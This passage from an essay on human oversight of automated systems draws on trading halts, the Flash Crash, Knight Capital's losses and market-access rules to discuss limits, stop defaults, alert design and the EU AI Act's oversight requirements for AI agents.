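When an exchange halts the whole market, buyers and sellers stop together, but if ten market makers pause their own programs separately, sellers can keep sending orders to a market with few buyers left. According to the official report on the Flash Crash, one firm's withdrawal might not matter much, but many withdrawals at the same time could cause a liquidity crisis.

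Each firm's pause can therefore be sensible even when the combined effect of the pauses is terrible. Firms could reduce the danger by using different thresholds, or by trading smaller amounts before they stop completely. But a firm has little reason to stay in the market for the benefit of others, and it usually doesn't know when its competitors will pause.

Regulators instead made the consequences less severe by banning the absurd prices that market makers had displayed and introducing pauses for single stocks. These pauses stop both sides, but they can become very common when people are busiest. More than 28 percent of the stocks on the two main US exchanges had at least one pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4 percent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. A single pause helps a trader who needs five minutes to check a stock,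 but that trader can't check twenty stocks paused at the same time.

### Limits and stop controls

A limit fixed in advance avoids most of these problems because nobody has to respond in time. At Citigroup, such limits blocked more than half of the mistaken order before anyone understood what had happened. A limit on price or speed might also have slowed the mutual fund's program in 2010.

Limits can become outdated, however. In 1988 the US exchanges set their market-wide thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. By 1996 the market had risen so much that the same point falls equaled only 4.5 and 7 percent. The exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, but not by enough to prevent the unnecessary halts that October. They then switched to percentages, starting at 10 percent, which was too high to halt trading during the 9 percent fall of May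 2010. People therefore have to keep reviewing limits, but they can do so without rushing.

AI agents can have limits too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgment. For example, an agent that buys stock for a shop could have a maximum order size. IT Brew quotes a former consultant who worries that agents ordering a year's supply at once could disrupt prices in markets without circuit breakers.

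When a problem gets past the limits, people need a way to stop the system before they know the cause. Knight, for example, could have had a rule to disconnect its router whenever unexplained positions exceeded a set amount.

The market-wide halts of March 2020 show how fast such a control can be when the people operating it are well prepared. The Chicago futures exchange had no automatic connection to the halt, so its staff had to stop trading by hand. They were on a conference call with the other exchanges before each halt began, and they didn't have to diagnose anything or decide whether to stop. Stopping trading still took about a minute each time, during which about 4,400 contracts changed hands. That is fast enough for a problem that develops over an hour, but far too slow for the last 15 seconds of the Flash Crash.

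### When stopping does harm

Stopping a market or an automated program isn't always safe. When the US market closed early in October 1997, one firm lost more than $1 million because it couldn't close out an option position. Traders told the SEC that many firms could have suffered severe losses if the early close had come on a day when a large number of options expired. A bank may also be in more danger after switching off a program that protects it against losses.

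A designer who has to choose what happens when nobody answers can compare the two mistakes. Let p be the chance that the system has gone wrong, C the harm if a faulty system continues until someone responds, and S the harm if a sound system stops for the same time. Stopping is the better default when

p × C > (1 − p) × S

which is the same as

p > S / (S + C)

Suppose a faulty order router would lose $10 million a minute, as Knight's did on average, and nobody is likely to respond for ten minutes. C is then $100 million. If stopping a sound router would cost $1 million in lost business (S), the router should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. For a program that protects a bank against losses, C might be $20 million and S $50 million, so the program should keep running unless the chance of a fault is above about 71 percent. If one in ten alarms on each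 system is correct, an alarm should stop the router by default, but the protective program should keep running.

These estimates will be rough, but the answer often doesn't depend on exact numbers. The router, for example, should stop even if the designer has underestimated the cost of stopping by a factor of ten. When the two sides are close, a partial stop may be better than either stopping or continuing as normal. The program could refuse new risks but still complete trades that reduce existing ones, or it could run at a tenth of its normal speed. The default may also have to change with the situation, for instance on days when many options expire. A firm that considers only its own losses will underestimate S if many others are likely to stop at the same moment.

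Some dangerous decisions, such as a car's emergency braking, can't wait for a person, so people have to control them in advance through limits and defaults. Some proposals assign decisions by risk alone, which is a reasonable start but doesn't account for how much time each decision allows. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), for example, would let AI systems handle routine tasks, have people supervise moderately risky ones, and leave the most dangerous decisions to people.

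### Alerts, rehearsal and later review

The other designs help mainly by reducing the number of decisions or the time each one takes. Milford Haven's operators faced 25 alarms a minute and needed fewer alarms more than faster reactions. Besides removing useless alerts, designers can group related ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together. If one eight-minute review replaces 12 two-minute reviews, it saves 16 minutes, and the reviewer can see how the changes fit together. But the agent then finishes all 12 steps before anyone looks, so this suits only steps that people can undo. Automatic checks can also handle questions that need no judgment.

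Ranking alerts matters as much as limiting their number, because a reviewer who runs out of time should miss the least important ones. Citigroup's filter was risky because it hid most of the suspended orders. A safer design would show the combined size of the orders it filters out.

The best evidence for rehearsal comes from aviation, where unpredictable practice helped pilots much more than repeating the same exercise. Exchanges also rehearse trading halts together four times a year. While preparing a test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening after a halt that lasts all day, and in March 2020 they agreed on a common procedure. Finding such differences may be as valuable as making people faster.

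The halts of March 2020 also gave trading firms practice. Firms were unsure about some of the exchanges' procedures at the first halt, but much less so afterwards. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt. This may partly reflect learning, but the fourth halt was also easier because it came in the middle of the day, after a gradual fall, when all the stocks had already been trading.

People who approve agents' actions for hours also need protection against fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Researchers have yet to show how much these measures help people who supervise AI agents.

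If people can undo an action, they may not need to approve it beforehand. Reviewing it afterwards doesn't work when the action can't be undone, as with a leaked document or a missile. After the halts of March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through too late, under rules that everyone knew in advance. During the Flash Crash, firms didn't know which trades would be cancelled. Later review works best when people know beforehand what will be undone and who will bear the cost.

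### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, override it and resist relying on it too much. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that brings it to a safe state.

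The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's current text shows which date applies.

A 2017 EU regulation sets separate rules for trading algorithms. Investment firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. They must also monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the triggering event.

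The US market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight, relies more on limits set in advance. Brokers must have automatic controls that check each order before it reaches an exchange and block it if it exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold or looks like a mistake. They must also review these controls regularly.

| Rule | Time standard | Workload standard |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | None in figures | None |
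| EU rules for trading algorithms | Alerts within five seconds, but no limit on how long a person takes to respond | "Sufficient" staff, without a number |
| US market access rule | Checks before each order, but no limit on how long a person takes to respond | None |

A firm could therefore comply with the five-second rule and still fail the time condition. In the May 6 example, an alert five seconds after the steepest fall began would have left ten seconds to respond, less than even the rehearsed manager needed. The AI Act is less specific. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

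Regulators could require each firm to state how long a person needs to make a decision, how long the person has, how many decisions arrive on a bad day and how many people are there to make them. An inspector could then compare those figures with the firm's logs. Each firm would need its own figures because a hospital and a stock exchange have very different amounts of time to respond.
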